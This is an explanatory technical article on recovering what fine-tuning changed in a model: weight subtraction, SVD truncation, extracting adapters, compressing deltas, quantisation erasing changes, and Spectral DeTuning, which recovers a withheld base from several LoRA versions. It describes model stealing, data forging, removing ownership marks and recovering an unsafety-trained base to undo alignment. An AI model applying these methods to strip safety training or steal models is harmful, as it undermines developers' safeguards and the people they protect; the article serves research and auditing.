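# Recovering the hidden changes in a fine-tuned model

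## What does it mean to recover a change, and who would want to?

Most developers of large AI models start with a base model that a company or laboratory has already trained, at great expense, on an enormous body of text or images. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. Fine-tuning can turn a general language model into a medical assistant, teach an image generator one person's face, or make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. Many base models are free to download. The fine-tuned version may be public too, or its owner may keep it on a server and only let others query it. Either way, outsiders can try to work out what the fine-tuning changed, and thieves and auditors use the same mathematics to do it.

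### Weights, activations and logits

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix, adds a fixed offset (the bias) to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of the matrices are called weights, and training adjusts them. A neuron is one row of a matrix together with its bias and nonlinear function, and the neurons between input and output are called hidden neurons. The list of numbers a layer produces is its activation, which depends on the input, while the weights stay the same from one query to the next.

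A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, the logit, for how well it would come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the whole model as softmax(W · g(p)), where p is the prompt, g(p) the activation just before the last layer and W the last weight matrix. In the LLaMA models, g(p) has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Even this last step loses some information. Logits of 2 and 0 give the same two probabilities as logits of 5 and 3, so the probabilities alone determine the logits only up to an added constant.

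### The weight difference and its rank

Write f(x; W) for the base model's output on input x, with W standing for all its weights. Fine-tuning starts at W and moves each weight in many small steps, which ends in a modified model f(x; W + ΔW). The weight difference ΔW has as many entries as W itself, about 175 billion in the case of OpenAI's GPT-3. For a toy layer with two inputs and two neurons it might look like this:

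```
     W              ΔW            W + ΔW
  [ 1  0 ]       [ 2  4 ]       [ 3  4 ]
  [ 3  1 ]   +   [ 1  2 ]   =   [ 4  3 ]
```

Given an input (x₁, x₂), this ΔW adds (x₁ + 2x₂) times the vector (2, 1) to the layer's original output. The addition always points along (2, 1) and only its size varies; for the input (2, −1) it is zero. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts, so this ΔW has rank one. Most 2 × 2 matrices have rank two.

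A low-rank change takes little space to store because its matrix is the product BA of two thin ones, here the column (2, 1) and the row (1, 2). This saves nothing in the toy example, but a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, a common size in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, and a rank-4 change to it needs fewer than 100,000. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in a training method that freezes W and trains only B and A. On GPT-3, with rank 4 and only two kinds of attention matrix adapted, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. The owner of this small file, called a LoRA adapter, can distribute it separately or add BA to W and publish only the sum. Anyone who kept BA can subtract it to restore W, but an outsider with a single merged model can't, because one matrix can be split into a base and a low-rank remainder in infinitely many ways.

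### What the observer holds

How hard recovery is depends first on access. The table sets out four situations.

| The observer has | What the observer can compute directly | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of both the base and the fine-tuned model | ΔW, by subtracting matrix from matrix | The purpose of the change and the data behind it |
| The base weights, and answers from the modified model | Both models' outputs on any input the observer sends, side by side | ΔW, and the modified model's behaviour on all other inputs |
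| The weights of several fine-tuned models, but no base | The difference between any two of them, ΔW₁ − ΔW₂ | The base, and each ΔW on its own |
| Answers from the modified model, and a guess at its base | The modified model's outputs, and how closely the suspected base matches them | ΔW, and whether the guess is right |

White-box access means having a model's weights, and black-box access means being able to send it inputs and see its outputs. The case where the base model's weights are unavailable comes from *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024). Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another with the same base cancels the base and leaves only the difference between their two changes. The rank of that difference is at most the sum of the ranks of the two changes.

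Black-box access varies in how much of a model's output users can see. A service may return only text. Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned every logit, but several returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, up to 300 in OpenAI's case. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers notified them.

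Guessing the base model is also a practical problem. In March 2026 the code editor company Cursor released a coding model named Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model, whereas eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits it to users who spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company. Cursor said the base accounted for about a quarter of the total computing effort, which leaves about three quarters for the further training.

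### Five things one might recover

"Recovering the change" can mean at least five things. An observer may want the exact ΔW, or only its direction (its pattern without its size). They may instead want the modified function (any program that gives the same answers as the modified model), a description in words of what the fine-tuning was for, or the training data.

Someone who has the exact ΔW and the base also has the function, because they can add the two and run the result. ΔW on its own gives much less. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) show in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that deciding from two networks' weights whether they compute the same function is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Even someone with both sets of weights may therefore be unable to prove that a given ΔW makes no difference to behaviour,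 let alone say what it is for. The direction alone gives even less. In the toy layer, an observer who knows only that ΔW is some multiple of the matrix shown can't tell whether the layer barely moved or changed completely. A description can be quite easy to get but no help in recovering anything else. A person who notices that a chatbot answers everything in legal language can describe its fine-tuning fairly well without knowing how its weights changed.

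Training data is harder to recover, because different data can produce the same ΔW. Suppose a model with a single weight w = 1 predicts y as wx, and we train it for one step on half the squared error. The step depends on the gradient, (wx − y)x. For the data point x = 2, y = 5, the gradient is −3 × 2 = −6. For x = 3, y = 5, it is −2 × 3 = −6. Both points change the weight by the same amount, so someone who sees only the weights can't tell which one the developer used.

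Deliberately exploiting this ambiguity is called forging. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes how to replace the examples in a training log with examples from another dataset so that the log is still consistent with the same weights, within a tolerance. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a model owner could use forging to "prove" that a record was never in the training set when it was.

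The ambiguity has limits, though. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that in linear regression the points that exactly reproduce a given step have measure zero, like a curve in the plane, and that allowing a small tolerance still leaves a tightly constrained set. That result covers one step on one point, whereas a real ΔW sums many steps over many examples, which presumably leaves more room for coincidence.

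Having the training data is not enough to recover the exact function, either. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* notes that noise in the hardware's arithmetic prevents an exact rerun of training, even from a full log. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the best copy reached only 93.4% fidelity, even though the copier had all the training data and every training setting.

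### Why outputs do not fix the weights

Knowing a model's output for every input is not enough to determine its weights. In the modified toy layer, one neuron computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the other 4x₁ + 3x₂. If the next layer adds the first activation to twice the second, the input (1, 0) gives 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Swapping the two neurons, along with their outgoing weights, only reorders the sum to 2 × 4 + 3, so the output is the same for this and every other input. Nobody can therefore tell the two versions apart by querying them, even though their weight matrices differ.

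*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes this out for a layer of any width. With w, b and a for a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, σ for the nonlinear function and π for any reordering,

Σⱼ a_π(j) σ(w_π(j) · x + b_π(j)) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ).

A layer of d neurons has d! such orderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), or 3,628,800 for ten neurons. ReLU networks also allow one free scaling factor per neuron. For example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights changes nothing downstream. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues further symmetries in transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. In an attention head (the component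 that relates tokens to one another), the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, so any invertible matrix can be multiplied into one if its inverse is multiplied into the other. Similarly, doubling B and halving A in a LoRA adapter leaves ΔW unchanged.

Changes of this kind are weight symmetries. Weights are identifiable up to a set of symmetries if any two settings that compute the same function differ only by a symmetry from that set. According to Zhao and colleagues, this holds under known conditions for feedforward tanh networks, whose only symmetries are reordering neurons and flipping their signs. In ReLU networks, reordering and rescaling neurons don't account for every case. For example, a neuron with weight 0 and bias 0 always outputs zero, and so does one with weight 0 and bias −1, but neither operation turns one into the other. Rolnick and Körding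 (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that queries often suffice to recover a ReLU network's weights up to order and scale. They also found that a non-negligible share of networks have extra symmetries.

For transformers, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last weight matrix only up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix, where h is the length of g(p). At h = 2,048, the unknown matrix has about 4.2 million entries. They proved that black-box access to the logits can never reveal the last weight matrix exactly if the model has residual connections (paths that carry a layer's input around the layer). Their work also included a refinement, examined in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), that narrows the unknown matrix to an orthogonal one, in effect a rotation or reflection. This roughly halves the number of independent unknowns, but Carlini and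 colleagues had an efficient algorithm only for the looser version.

All this bears on subtraction, even for someone who holds both sets of weights. Subtract the toy base from the modified layer with its two neurons swapped:

```
  [ 4  3 ]       [ 1  0 ]       [ 3  3 ]
  [ 3  4 ]   −   [ 3  1 ]   =   [ 0  3 ]
```

The result has rank two and looks nothing like the simple change the developer made. Ordinary fine-tuning avoids this problem because it starts from the base model and adjusts each weight in place, so the neurons keep their order. It arises when someone shuffles the neurons to disguise a model's origin, or when the second model is a copy that a thief trained separately. In those cases, subtracting the weights reveals little until the observer matches the neurons up again.

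### Who wants the change

A copier wants a model that does what the fine-tuned one does, without paying to collect the data and train on it. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, add that a thief can study a copy offline or fine-tune it for harmful purposes, where the original service's controls don't apply. Horwitz and colleagues consider a different copier, who wants to recover the base model to undo fine-tuning that made it safer.

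A privacy attacker wants the training data, or at least to learn something narrower about it, such as whether it included one patient's record (membership inference). Jagielski and colleagues classify this as reconnaissance, in which the attacker builds a copy of the model and uses it to prepare an attack on the original.

Auditors may be regulators, customers, safety researchers or authors who suspect that a developer trained on their work. They want a description of the change, including any behaviour the developer hid, and sometimes proof of which base model was fine-tuned. Model owners also run their own kind of audit. Some train a model to give distinctive responses to secret inputs so that they can later test a suspected copy. A thief who finds the part of the weights that carries this ownership mark can try to remove it and deny where the model came from.

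These parties need different kinds of likeness between copy and original. Task accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Fidelity is the share that match the original's answers, right or wrong. Suppose the original gets eight of ten questions right:

- Copy A repeats all ten answers, errors included: fidelity 100%, accuracy 80%.
- Copy B repeats the eight correct answers and corrects the other two: fidelity 80%, accuracy 100%.

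A thief who wants a working product would take copy B, but an auditor or a privacy attacker needs copy A because the errors are part of the evidence.

A fidelity score depends on which inputs are used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity as the probability that the copy and the original choose the same label on an input drawn from a stated distribution. They reserve "functionally equivalent" for agreement on every possible input, the stricter notion that Carlini and colleagues call "fidelity". To show how the two can differ, Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that output zero except on a tiny fraction of inputs. With features that take 256 values, as pixels do, a network twelve neurons wide can be built to output zero on all but about one in 4.3 billion inputs. A copy that always outputs zero would score almost perfect fidelity on random inputs but lack the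 one behaviour an auditor was looking for.

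## What does subtracting the two sets of weights reveal?

An observer who has both models' weights can subtract one set from the other to get ΔW exactly, apart from any rounding when the developer saved them. But these billions of small numbers don't explain anything on their own, so the observer still has to find a shorter description of ΔW and work out how much of it affects the model's behaviour.

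### Breaking the difference into directions

The usual tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input points along a direction v, multiplies that amount by σ and adds the result to the output along a direction u. The v's are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the u's. The σ's are the singular values, in descending order. The toy change with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) has only one piece, with v = (1, 2)/√5, u = (2, 1)/√5 and σ = 5.

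A real ΔW can have thousands of pieces, many of them weak, and dropping the weak ones saves space. For example, the change that turns the input (x₁, x₂, x₃) into (3x₁, x₂, 0.5x₃) has singular values 3, 1 and 0.5. Their squares add up to 9 + 1 + 0.25 = 10.25, which is also the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Engineers call this total the energy. Keeping only the first piece retains 9/10.25, or 87.8%, of the energy. The output error is then at most 1 per unit of input, a maximum reached by the input (0, 1, 0). Keeping the first two pieces retains 97.6% of the energy and halves the maximum error to 0.5.

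Keeping only the first r pieces of the SVD gives the smallest total squared error of any matrix of rank r or less, by the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936. It also gives the smallest worst-case output error.

However, the theorem covers only the matrix, not the rest of the model. If the inputs that reach this layer in practice always have x₁ = 0, the piece with 87.8% of the energy has no effect, and the rank-one version, which keeps only that piece, loses the entire effect of the fine-tuning. Later layers can also amplify a weak piece or suppress a strong one.

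Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that most of the resulting gain in reasoning came from the first piece of ΔW, although that piece didn't hold most of the energy and had no effect until it was scaled up. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports something similar for updates transferred between models. Transferring a rank-one part, rescaled to the size of the full update, gave a score of 81.0 on the MathVista benchmark, and a rank-eight part gave 79.5. Both results relied on rescaling, so neither shows that truncating ΔW to rank one is enough to keep the gain.

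### Extracting an adapter from a finished model

One server can hold a single base model in memory and swap in small LoRA adapters for different customers. Fully fine-tuned models don't come with adapters, so Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025), in *PHLoRA*, extracted them afterwards. For each weight matrix in the attention and feedforward layers, they subtracted the base, computed the SVD and kept the r strongest pieces. They then multiplied the square roots of the singular values into both sides:

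B = UᵣΣᵣ^½,  A = Σᵣ^½Vᵣᵀ

The product BA is the truncated ΔW in the format of an ordinary adapter. The procedure needs both sets of weights but no training data or further training.

The researchers tested it on three of Amazon's Nova models: Micro, which handles only text, and Lite and Pro, which also take images and video. They fine-tuned all three on financial questions about tables and text (TAT-QA, 2,830 training examples), extraction of medical facts (MKFE, 1,000) and medical multiple-choice questions (MedMCQA, 20,000). Lite and Pro also learned to answer questions about radiology images (VQA-RAD, 1,793) and to caption videos (2,000). Here are some of the scores, with the share of energy each adapter retained:

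| Model and test | Base | Full fine-tuning | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro, TAT-QA accuracy | 0 | 85.0 | 83.5 (44%) | 84.1 (52%) | 85.0 (77%) |
| Micro, MedMCQA accuracy | 0.0 | 60.5 | 60.8 (37%) | 60.6 (46%) | 60.9 (78%) |
| Lite, VQA-RAD similarity | 23.2 | 54.9 | 58.6 (37%) | 57.6 (45%) | 55.0 (71%) |
| Pro, TAT-QA exact match | 0 | 62.5 | 55.2 (42%) | 58.0 (50%) | 61.0 (75%) |
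| Pro, MKFE key overlap | 50.0 | 99.5 | 100 (36%) | 100 (43%) | 50.0 (68%) |

Across all models and tasks, rank 32 kept 35–44% of the energy, rank 64 kept 41–52% and rank 512 kept 68–78%. The paper's abstract describes the preserved energy as high, which overstates it for the two lower ranks, but the scores still held up. At rank 32, Micro answered eight fewer of the 565 TAT-QA questions correctly. Exact match on Pro fell more, and higher ranks recovered most of the loss.

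Retaining more energy didn't always improve the score. On VQA-RAD, Lite did best with the smallest adapter, which beat even full fine-tuning. On MKFE, Pro had perfect scores at ranks 32 and 64 but only matched the base model at rank 512. Vasani and colleagues don't explain this drop, and a failed run seems at least as likely as a real effect of rank. They concede that energy curves aren't a reliable way to choose the rank, so anyone extracting an adapter has to test different ranks.

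The table's results are weaker evidence than they appear for someone trying to recover a model rather than serve it cheaply. The test prompts deliberately omitted formatting instructions, and the base models scored near zero on MedMCQA, well below chance. Much of the fine-tuning must therefore have taught the answer format, and a few strong directions may be enough to capture that. The scores also measure how well a model answers, not how closely it matches the original fine-tuned model, so an adapter could lose some rare behaviour without scoring lower.

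### How coarsely can one store a difference?

Truncation keeps a few directions precisely, while *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) keeps every entry of ΔW coarsely. It stores each entry's sign, which takes one bit, and a single scale for the whole matrix, the average absolute value. The toy entries 2, 4, 1 and 2 would all become 2.25, which still preserves 81% of the toy matrix's energy. If the entries of a large matrix follow a bell curve centred on zero, the share is 2/π, or about 64%, whatever the rank.

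The researchers then adjusted the scales so that the compressed model's logits matched the fine-tuned model's on 800 short passages of web text. This worked well on the models of the time. Llama 2-7B takes up 13.48 GB, while the compressed difference between it and its chat version takes up 1.24 GB. On GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, the base model scored 13.6, the chat model 22.7 and the compressed version 20.2.

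Low-rank truncation did worse in the same experiment. A rank-128 version, which takes about as much space as the signs, scored 17.8 on GSM8K. After the researchers tuned its factors to match the logits, it scored 11.8, below the base model. These scores are hard to reconcile with the Nova results, where rank 32 was usually enough, unless the chat model's fine-tuning was much heavier.

In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million maths examples. As the number of examples increased, the average absolute entry of ΔW rose from about 0.0005 to 0.0021, and the average singular value rose sevenfold. Compression became harder as the difference grew. Across five heavily fine-tuned models, one-bit coding lost 56% of the gains from fine-tuning. A truncated SVD lost 59% with the same storage and 36% with twice as much. BitDelta's listed scores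 are identical to those of plain one-bit coding, so Li and colleagues may have left out BitDelta's tuning step, which would make the comparison somewhat unfair.

Their explanation is that compression errors grow with ΔW. Scaling ΔW doesn't change the share of energy that compression retains, but it does change the size of the error. If the singular values 3, 1 and 0.5 are multiplied by ten, a rank-one approximation still keeps 87.8% of the energy, but the worst output error rises from 1 to 10. If the rest of the network can tolerate only a fixed amount of error, compressing the larger change will break it sooner. The differences also became more complex with more data, which probably contributed.

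Li and colleagues' own method first stores the signs and then applies a truncated SVD to the remaining error. It lost only 6% of the gain. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) also refines the one-bit approach, using a separate learned scale for each row or column.

A truncated SVD gives the best low-rank copy of a particular ΔW, by the Eckart–Young theorem, but training can find a different low-rank change that performs better on the task. In *D-QRELO*, a LoRA adapter trained from scratch on the maths data scored 49.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems, whereas a truncated SVD of about the same size scored 33.8. Li and colleagues also found that normalisation layers, which rescale activations and contain very few weights, were by far the most sensitive to compression for their size. The weights in these layers form lists rather than matrices, so anyone who looks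 only at the SVD will miss them.

### Signs of how the developer trained the model

The list of singular values, or spectrum, offers some evidence about the training method. If a developer merged one rank-16 adapter into a matrix, at most 16 singular values of ΔW rise above rounding noise. Full fine-tuning usually leaves many more. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, measured this in RoBERTa, a small language model, using the effective rank. This is a weighted count of directions, in which three equal singular values give 3, and the values 3, 1 and 0.5 give about 2.3. When the model was fully fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the effective rank stayed above 400. An adapter's effective rank can't exceed the rank its developer chose, but it can be much lower. With one setting of LoRA's scaling constant, even rank-768 adapters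 had an effective rank below 100.

A short spectrum doesn't prove that the developer used LoRA. In *Behemoth* (2026), fewer than 40 of 256 directions captured 95% of the weight change from a single edit made with full fine-tuning. LoRA can also produce a long spectrum if the developer merges several adapters, because their ranks add together.

Whether an update looks low-rank also depends on the measure, because a matrix can be nearly full rank and still be dominated by a few directions. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) cites earlier findings that full fine-tuning needs 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank to reach 90% of the energy, and that reinforcement learning produces updates of nearly full rank. It also finds that these same updates concentrate far more of their energy in the top few directions than random noise would.

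In their main comparison, Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the ten strongest singular directions of the whole fine-tuned matrix, W + ΔW, rather than those of ΔW alone, with every singular direction of the base matrix. LoRA often introduced strong directions unlike any in the base matrix, which they called intruder dimensions. These appeared in Llama 2-7B models with LoRA ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never put any in the top ten, and they were also absent from a rank-2,048 LoRA model trained on maths. Finding intruder dimensions is therefore stronger evidence for LoRA than their absence is against it.

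To see what these directions did, the researchers weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix. In a rank-256 maths model, cutting it to 30% of its strength lowered test accuracy by only 0.1% and reversed a third of the model's forgetting (the harm fine-tuning had done to its predictions on ordinary text). Weakening did more harm in a rank-one RoBERTa model, where a cut to 10% lowered accuracy by 18.7%. Still, a strong direction's main effect can be damage to the model, which is a problem for anyone searching the strongest directions for a hidden backdoor.

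### Adapter factors and the order of training

Some facts about the training are missing from ΔW altogether. An observer who subtracts a base from a merged LoRA model gets the product BA, but not the B and A that the developer trained. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A).

In a rank-two adapter where B has columns b₁ and b₂ and A has rows a₁ and a₂, replacing b₂ with b₁ + b₂ and a₁ with a₁ − a₂ leaves the product unchanged, because b₁(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ + b₂)a₂ = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) notes that all such pairs of factors give the same fine-tuned model. At rank 16, the matrix G that relates two such pairs has 256 entries, and ΔW contains no information about any of them. LoRA's scaling constant is also multiplied into the product, so it can't be recovered from ΔW either.

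This ambiguity doesn't affect someone copying an adapter, but it makes adapters harder to compare. *GPart* (2026) points out that methods which read B and A directly can depend on arbitrary features of the factorisation. To check an extracted adapter against the developer's file, an auditor can either multiply out each pair and compare the products, or compare the spaces of input and output directions that the adapters use. The second method works because *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves that the projections onto those spaces are the same for every G.

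Subtraction also can't separate successive stages of training. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter after each task and starting a new one. The final difference is ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔW₆, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. With only the first and last models, an observer can't tell how many stages there were either, because the sum of six rank-8 adapters could equally be one adapter of rank 48. The researchers saw intruder dimensions accumulate from task to task because they had saved the intermediate models.

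### Changes too small to survive rounding

Developers often train with 32-bit numbers but run or release the model in a 16-bit format called BF16. This format keeps about eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives typical figures. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its rounded value changes, and one step of reinforcement learning moves it by about 0.000003. The rounded value would therefore change only after at least a dozen steps in the same direction.

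*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured the effect on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. One update changed more than 99% of the 32-bit weights but only 0.6% of their BF16 versions. Over a long run, small changes add up in the 32-bit copy until they alter the BF16 version too. Still, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) lists a model in which 36.3% of the BF16 weights matched the base model's after extensive reinforcement learning. A zero in ΔW may therefore mean that training changed the weight too little to survive rounding. Subtraction still describes the released model correctly, since the rounded-off changes aren't in it.

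Quantisation, which stores weights in even fewer bits, can erase a whole intervention. If both models are available only in quantised form, subtraction gives

ΔW + (rounding error of the fine-tuned model) − (rounding error of the base).

With four bits, these errors can be much larger than ΔW. *QUAIL* (2026) examined a model after unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove particular knowledge. Unlearning changed the weights by 0.00003 on average and by 0.0165 at most, but neighbouring four-bit values were 0.268 apart. After rounding, at least 99.94% of the weights matched those of the model before unlearning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains why rounding to four bits effectively restores the earlier model, and suggests that eight bits can often preserve the change. But in *QUAIL*'s model, about 99% of the weights still matched at eight bits.

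Storing the difference separately avoids much of this problem. Liu and colleagues rounded only Llama 2-7B's base weights to eight bits, then added their compressed version of the difference between the chat and base weights. The resulting model scored 19.9 on GSM8K, compared with 20.2 using the unrounded base weights.

A larger change can survive four-bit rounding and still affect the model differently afterwards. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) studied models that had acquired a preference for pandas through LoRA training. By its measure, two four-bit formats preserved 99.8% and 99.4% of the weight difference. Yet one format raised the average probability of the models' top answer from 70% to 81%, an effect three to four times stronger than in models without the preference. An auditor with an almost perfect copy of ΔW would still have misjudged how strongly the released model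 favoured pandas if they had tested only the full-precision version.

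## Can the base model be recovered when only its fine-tuned versions are available?

A developer might keep a base model private, perhaps because it has had no safety training, and release only fine-tuned versions with LoRA updates merged into their weights. Outsiders then have no base to subtract, but if they recover it, they can compute ΔW for every version. In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues introduced Spectral DeTuning, which recovers the base almost exactly from a handful of such versions.

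### Why two versions are not enough

For each weight matrix, the attacker holds n released versions

W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ,  with rank(Mᵢ) ≤ r,

and has to find one shared W and n low-rank adapters Mᵢ that fit them all. A single version can't settle this, and subtracting one version from another leaves only M₁ − M₂. If both adapters have rank one and act in different directions, this difference has rank two. Suppose that it is zero except in its top left corner, which holds the matrix on the left here:

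```
  [ 1  0 ]     [ 1  t ]     [ 0   t ]
  [ 0  1 ]  =  [ 0  0 ]  −  [ 0  −1 ]
```

Both matrices on the right have rank one for every t, so each t gives a different pair of adapters and a different base, W′₁ − M₁. The two releases contain no evidence for one over another. Other splits are also possible, and for two rank-r adapters with no directions in common, the possible bases form a family with 2r² free parameters, or 512 at rank 16.

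Two fine-tuned versions of a 100 × 100 matrix don't determine the base, even though they supply 20,000 known numbers and the base and two rank-one adapters have only 10,398 unknowns. Most of the equations only confirm that the difference between the two versions has rank two.

A third version can determine the base. Suppose the true t is zero and the third adapter changes only the entry in the third row and third column. If the attacker guesses a base with some other t, subtracting it from the third version leaves a t in the first row and the change in the third row. That remainder has rank two, so the guess must be wrong. The same reasoning eliminates every other split. In exact arithmetic, three versions always determine the base if the adapters' input directions are linearly independent and their output directions are too.

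The base cannot be uniquely determined if the adapters are too similar. If every adapter writes along the same output direction u, so that Mᵢ = uaᵢᵀ, the attacker can subtract ucᵀ from every adapter and add it to the base, for any vector c, without changing any of the fine-tuned versions, however many there are. A change shared by all the versions is also indistinguishable from the base. If a developer safety-trains a model once and then makes several LoRA versions of the result, an attacker can recover at most the safety-trained model, not the original.

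### How Spectral DeTuning works

The method treats each weight matrix separately and alternates between guessing the adapters and guessing the base:

1. Average all the versions to get a first estimate of W.
2. Subtract the estimate from each version and keep the r strongest pieces of the SVD of what remains. These are the current guesses at the adapters.
3. Subtract each guessed adapter from its version and average the results to get a new estimate of W.
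4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

If three rank-one adapters add 3 to the first, second and third diagonal entries of a base matrix respectively, the average of the three fine-tuned versions is too high by 1 in each of those entries. Subtracting this average from the first version leaves (2, −1, −1) on the diagonal, and truncation to rank one keeps only the 2. Removing this guessed adapter leaves the first version too high by 1 in its first entry and correct elsewhere. The same steps leave each of the other two versions too high by 1 in its own entry, so the new average is too high by only 1/3 in each entry. The next round reduces the error to 1/9, and after ten rounds it is 1/59,049. With only two versions, their differences from the average are exact opposites, so the guessed adapters cancel and the estimate stays at the starting average.

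Steps 2 and 3 each have an exact solution and can't make the overall fit worse, but the search can still stall at a wrong answer. Horwitz and colleagues found that the search converged slowly and inaccurately at high ranks. They started with rank one, so that the method finds the strongest piece of each adapter first, and doubled the allowed rank whenever progress stopped. With this gradual increase, more than 95% of layers in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reached a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁶ or less, compared with fewer than 40% without it.

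The attacker doesn't need to know the adapters' ranks in advance, because they can be calculated from the differences between versions. The difference between two versions usually has the maximum possible rank, which is the sum of their adapters' ranks. For example, if three versions differ pairwise by ranks 40, 40 and 64, the adapters have ranks 8, 32 and 32. This method gave the right ranks in all of the several hundred combinations the researchers tried. It can also identify a version made from a different base model, because its difference from the others has full rank. The researchers used this to detect an adapted Stable Diffusion 1.4 model among versions of 1.5.

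### How close the recovered weights came

The researchers tested the method on a vision transformer that classifies images, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on the language model Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned the classifier on different image datasets and downloaded the Stable Diffusion adapters from Civitai, a public marketplace. They trained the Mistral versions first on example conversations and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

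The table compares the recovered base with a simple alternative, which is to use one of the fine-tuned versions as the guess. The weight errors are typical errors per weight, converted from the paper's logarithmic scores.

| Model | Adapters used | Weight error, fine-tuned → recovered | Behavioural distance from the true base, fine-tuned → recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 5, rank 16 | 0.005 → 0.00000001 | Activations: 0.1 → 0.000001 |
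| Stable Diffusion | 5, rank 32 | 0.0003 → 0.000000001 | Images: 0.514 → 0.009 |
| Mistral, conversations | 12, rank 64 | 0.00005 → 0.000000006 | Text (log scale): −1.0 → −9.3 |
| Mistral, DPO | 8, rank 64 | 0.00001 → 0.00000000001 | Text (log scale): −3.1 → −14.7 |

Averaging the fine-tuned versions barely helped. For Stable Diffusion, it lowered the image distance only from 0.514 to 0.482. Spectral DeTuning did not need training data or have to run the models. It could recover Mistral in under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

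The weight errors look slightly better than they should. The researchers averaged the logarithm of each layer's error so that a few layers that failed to converge wouldn't dominate the score, but this also hides those layers. If one layer has a mean squared error of 10⁻²⁰ and another has 10⁻⁴, the logarithmic average is 10⁻¹², even though the second layer may be no closer to the base model than before.

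The size of a weight error also doesn't show how much it affects the model's behaviour. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* describes a base language model with an accuracy of 59.5%. Adding random noise as large as the model's real post-training update cut accuracy to between 4% and 5%, while the real update raised it to 64.5%. Behavioural checks are therefore better evidence of recovery than weight error. They were convincing for the image models, but for Mistral's first stage the average text distance had a standard deviation of 6.9 across ten random selections of twelve adapters, so success probably depended a good deal on which adapters the attacker had.

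In practice, recovery required more than the three adapters that suffice in theory. With five rank-8 adapters, the image classifier's mean squared error was below 10⁻¹⁵. At rank 32, it was about 10⁻⁵ in one set of runs, hardly better than no recovery, and about 10⁻¹⁰ in another. The classifier's matrices are wide enough for three independent rank-32 adapters, so the adapters contained enough information and the search failed to find the solution. A better algorithm might need fewer adapters.

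All the base models in these tests were public, so the researchers could check their answers, but an attacker would have had no need to recover them. The experiments showed what would happen if a developer withheld a base model and released several versions aligned with LoRA, though in 2024 the researchers knew of none that had done so.

### What full fine-tuning changes

The method depends on a limit on the rank of the weight changes. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, so any matrix could be the base, because subtracting it from the fine-tuned weights would leave a valid change. Horwitz and colleagues left this case open and called it probably the hardest.

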